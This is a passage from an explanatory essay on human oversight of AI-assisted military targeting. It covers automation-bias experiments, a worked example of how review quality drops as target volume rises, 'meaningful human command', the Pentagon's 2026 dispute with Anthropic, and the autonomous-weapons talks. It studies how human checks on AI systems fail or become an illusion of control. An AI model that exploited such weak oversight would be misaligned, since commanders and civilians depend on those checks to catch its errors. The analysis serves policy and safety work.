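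Critics say that approval protects nobody unless the person giving it has enough time and information, and the power to object. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions both autonomous targeting tools and decision-support systems, the latter of which most existing rules largely leave out.

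*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning from five witnesses that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Anna Mysyshyn, Amanda Klasing and Joe Chapa discussed approval, the time available for it, auditing and training.

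Psychologists and computer scientists have made the same argument about AI in general. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say an overseer must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and be able to change the outcome. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

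In a targeting cell, then, an officer may have full legal authority to reject a target but no reason to use it. If the screen shows a Revolutionary Guard facility marked high priority and hundreds of other targets are waiting, the natural response is to approve. An officer who has doubts must also be willing to slow an attack that the president has ordered.

Critics cannot show that AI has weakened control by pointing to hasty approvals alone, because people approved targets hastily long before machine learning. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one type of military system often do not apply to another. Automation bias is a serious objection to software that nominates people or buildings for attack, but a minor one to software that counts spare parts. It takes a different form in an autonomous weapon, where nobody reviews the individual target.

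The critics' case against Maven in particular also depends on review times, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. The Pentagon could answer the critics by publishing those times.

### An invented example: twice the targets, three times the errors

In this invented example, software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The number that pass is:

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

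The headquarters then doubles the number of recommendations without adding reviewers. The software is no less accurate, but each target gets half as much time, and the catch rate falls to 40%:

2,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 60

The number of recommendations has doubled, but the number of wrong targets that pass review has tripled, from 20 to 60. If reviewers had still caught 60% of the errors, 40 would have passed, so half of the increase comes from the larger volume and half from weaker checking. To keep the number at 20, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors, or developers would have to reduce the software's error rate from 5% to about 1.7%.

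A commander who looked at the share of approved targets that are correct could easily miss the change. If reviewers never reject a correct target, that share falls only from about 98% to 97%, even though they approve 40 more wrong targets.

An official could fairly reply that the headquarters also approved 1,900 correct targets instead of 950, which might shorten the war and save more lives than are lost to the extra errors. That depends on the targets. Destroying another 950 might well have that effect if they were missile launchers, but probably not if they were empty barracks.

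The catch rate also depends on why the errors occurred. Suppose all 50 wrong targets in the first case come from outdated entries in one database, and the reviewers check each target against that same database. They would catch hardly any of the errors, however long they took. They would need an independent source, such as a recent satellite image, to catch them.

### Do people overrule wrong advice?

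Experiments since 2020 give some idea of how often people catch AI errors, although most come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the 10 practice cases and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

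| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. By this measure, a catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. The sample was small, though, and choosing between neighbouring categories for a mammogram is harder than checking whether a building has a playground.

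Doctors can be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people as from AI. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays, some of it wrong, and labelled it as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy under either label. Officers in the Vincennes case similarly trusted colleagues who gave them the wrong altitude. These findings suggest that warning reviewers about AI in particular will not solve the problem.

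Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot offered an opinion that was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, people changed their minds in more than half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not trained military staff, and they could not look at the image again. An officer who sees only a label is in much the same position, though one who can reopen the image should do better.

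A broader result complicates both sides' arguments. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tasks:

- People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on average.
- People working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 on average.

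The 0.64 supports officials who say that AI improves human decisions, but the 0.23 counts against the assumption that adding a person makes a system more accurate. The outcome depended partly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse, because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice.

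For targeting, this means a reviewer is most useful where people still know something the software does not. At Minab, one analyst had such knowledge, but it never reached the people who reviewed the target. The average also covers many civilian tasks in which all mistakes count equally, but a commander may sensibly accept a reviewer who rejects some valid targets if that reviewer also stops an attack on a school.

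### Command instead of control

A third group thinks the argument about approval is too narrow. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with a standard based on how officers already direct other people. The group thinks "control" assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage them closely, which becomes impractical as one person takes responsibility for more machines.

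They take their model from *mission command*, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. It has four functions:

1. The commander states the intent, meaning the purpose of the operation and the result it should produce.
2. The commander establishes who is responsible for what.
3. The commander sets rules and constraints, including how much risk is acceptable.
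4. The commander monitors progress and reassesses the situation.

Under this approach, the important human decisions come before the attack, when the commander chooses what to delegate and within what limits. The commander remains responsible throughout. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian military doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority and accountability among the things a commander has, and decision-making and leadership among the things a commander does.

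For example, a commander could let software nominate mobile missile launchers inside a given area for six hours, but forbid it to propose anything near a hospital or school. If a target was a building whose use nobody had confirmed in the past year, an analyst would have to examine a new image before anyone could approve it. This last rule would have sent the Minab site to an analyst, provided that the database recorded when somebody had last confirmed the site's use. The rule would add little time for targets with fresh intelligence, whereas requiring the same review for every target would direct most of the effort to where it was least useful.

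The best argument for command over control is that a person who spends an hour setting good limits may prevent more mistakes than one who spends the same hour approving 1,000 targets. The idea resembles John Hawley's 1994 plan for Patriot crews, in which operators would set the conditions for the machine's share of the work.

The argument's weak point is its comparison of machines to subordinates. Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant who sees children in the yard of a supposed barracks will probably realise that the order no longer makes sense, because the lieutenant knows why the commander gave it. Software may follow the order's limits exactly without recognising that the order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

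Responsibility in the chain of command also has little effect if nobody enforces it. When the UN mission reported on Minab, more than six months after the strike, the United States had not published its own findings or publicly accepted responsibility. If a standard moved human judgement from the individual strike to the original order, examining that order afterwards would become more important.

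### The 2026 strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's policy in 2026 prioritized speed. In January Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set a goal of making new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. The strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using models that do not behave exactly as their users want. It also called for contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the AI the department buys.

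If China adopts better models sooner, American forces could face an opponent that plans faster than they do. Models also improve so quickly that a year of testing might leave troops with an obsolete one. But 30 days is a short time to learn how a new model changes a system as complicated as Maven, or to teach 100,000 users where the model fails.

The contract terms led to a public conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven. Anthropic would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon answered that it would obey the law and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that could endanger national security, and the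 company went to court. Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic". According to Palantir's technology chief, the military had replaced Claude by October.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that software will stay available during an operation. But a company may know its model's weaknesses better than a new customer does, and because the law sets few explicit limits on AI in targeting, "any lawful use" is a very broad permission.

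The dispute had less to do with human approval of Maven's targets than the publicity suggested. Lyngaas reports that Claude was among the tools that helped flag potential targets in Iran. A person approved those targets, so Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons did not rule out this use. That limit was roughly the same as the one in Directive 3000.09. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits, the process that led to the Minab strike could have been the same.

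### Diplomacy up to December 2026

By 2025 the group of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva had moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new phrase combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. This makes agreement easier, but each side can still emphasise the term it prefers.

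Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to start formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and about 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

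The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) ("Russia blocked an agreement on limiting autonomous weapons during UN talks") puts most of the blame on Russia for drawing out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or could accept a protocol, though it has reason to want autonomous drones that work despite Russian jamming.

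The talks ran through the night and ended early on 21 November. The parties gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should bind states. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

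Even the agreement that campaigners want might not affect Maven. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons at issue as ones that can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, whereas Maven requires human approval. Governments could still apply the "judgement and control" standard to decision-support systems, but the new mandate covers autonomous weapons.

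### Which remedies would help

*Audit records* would address the main unknown about Minab. Software can log which evidence a reviewer opened, how long they spent on it and whether they changed anything. Investigators could then see whether approval was a formality, and commanders could find overloaded reviewers before an accident happened. However, a reviewer can open an image without studying it, and the log would protect civilians only if someone outside the targeting cell read it.

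Records of the data's history matter just as much. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* describes an audit of Advana, a Pentagon data platform that is separate from Maven. Auditors found that the AI office lacked data-sharing agreements with 78 of 387 source systems and had not set up checks to ensure that incoming data were accurate and complete. The office rejected ten of the auditors' 12 recommendations. It took over Maven in 2026, so its attitude to such checks is relevant, although the audit does not show that Maven has the same faults.

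*Time standards* would set a minimum time for reviewing each target. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would take one reviewer about 83 hours, or ten reviewers just over eight. That is practical for a list of buildings drawn up before a war, but a fixed minimum makes no sense for a missile about to hit a base, so the standards would have to vary with the type of target. They would also have to specify what reviewers must examine, since those who checked Lavender's targets reportedly lacked evidence as well as time.

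*Operator training* has some support from the mammogram experiment, where experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better, but a short introduction to AI may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 people in nine countries on identifying aircraft with help from either AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to rely on it, those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. If trainers also planted errors in exercises run at different speeds, they could measure the share of errors operators caught at each speed, and commanders could use those results to decide how many targets a team should review in an hour.

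*Acquisition checks* happen before any of this, when the Pentagon decides what to buy. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's standard process for buying software and compared it with an ordinary software programme. They found that the process handled cybersecurity and frequent releases well, but gave weak or no direction on where training data come from, how to trace a model's behaviour, when to retrain it and how to detect declining performance. Other documents cover some of these subjects, but programme offices have to find and interpret that guidance themselves. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing process.

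Such a route would still need someone to decide what counts as good enough. War on the Rocks' *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* (2025) points out that testers would probably define trustworthy AI as secure and verifiable, operators as AI they are willing to use, and lawyers as explainable and under human control. A system could satisfy operators because it is fast and easy to use, yet give lawyers no way to see how old the intelligence is.

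A contract can at least settle who is supposed to check whether intelligence is out of date. At Central Command, some staff thought Maven would flag outdated intelligence, while Palantir considered the data to be the government's responsibility. A written requirement to show when someone last verified each target, and a test of that display, would have exposed this misunderstanding before the war.
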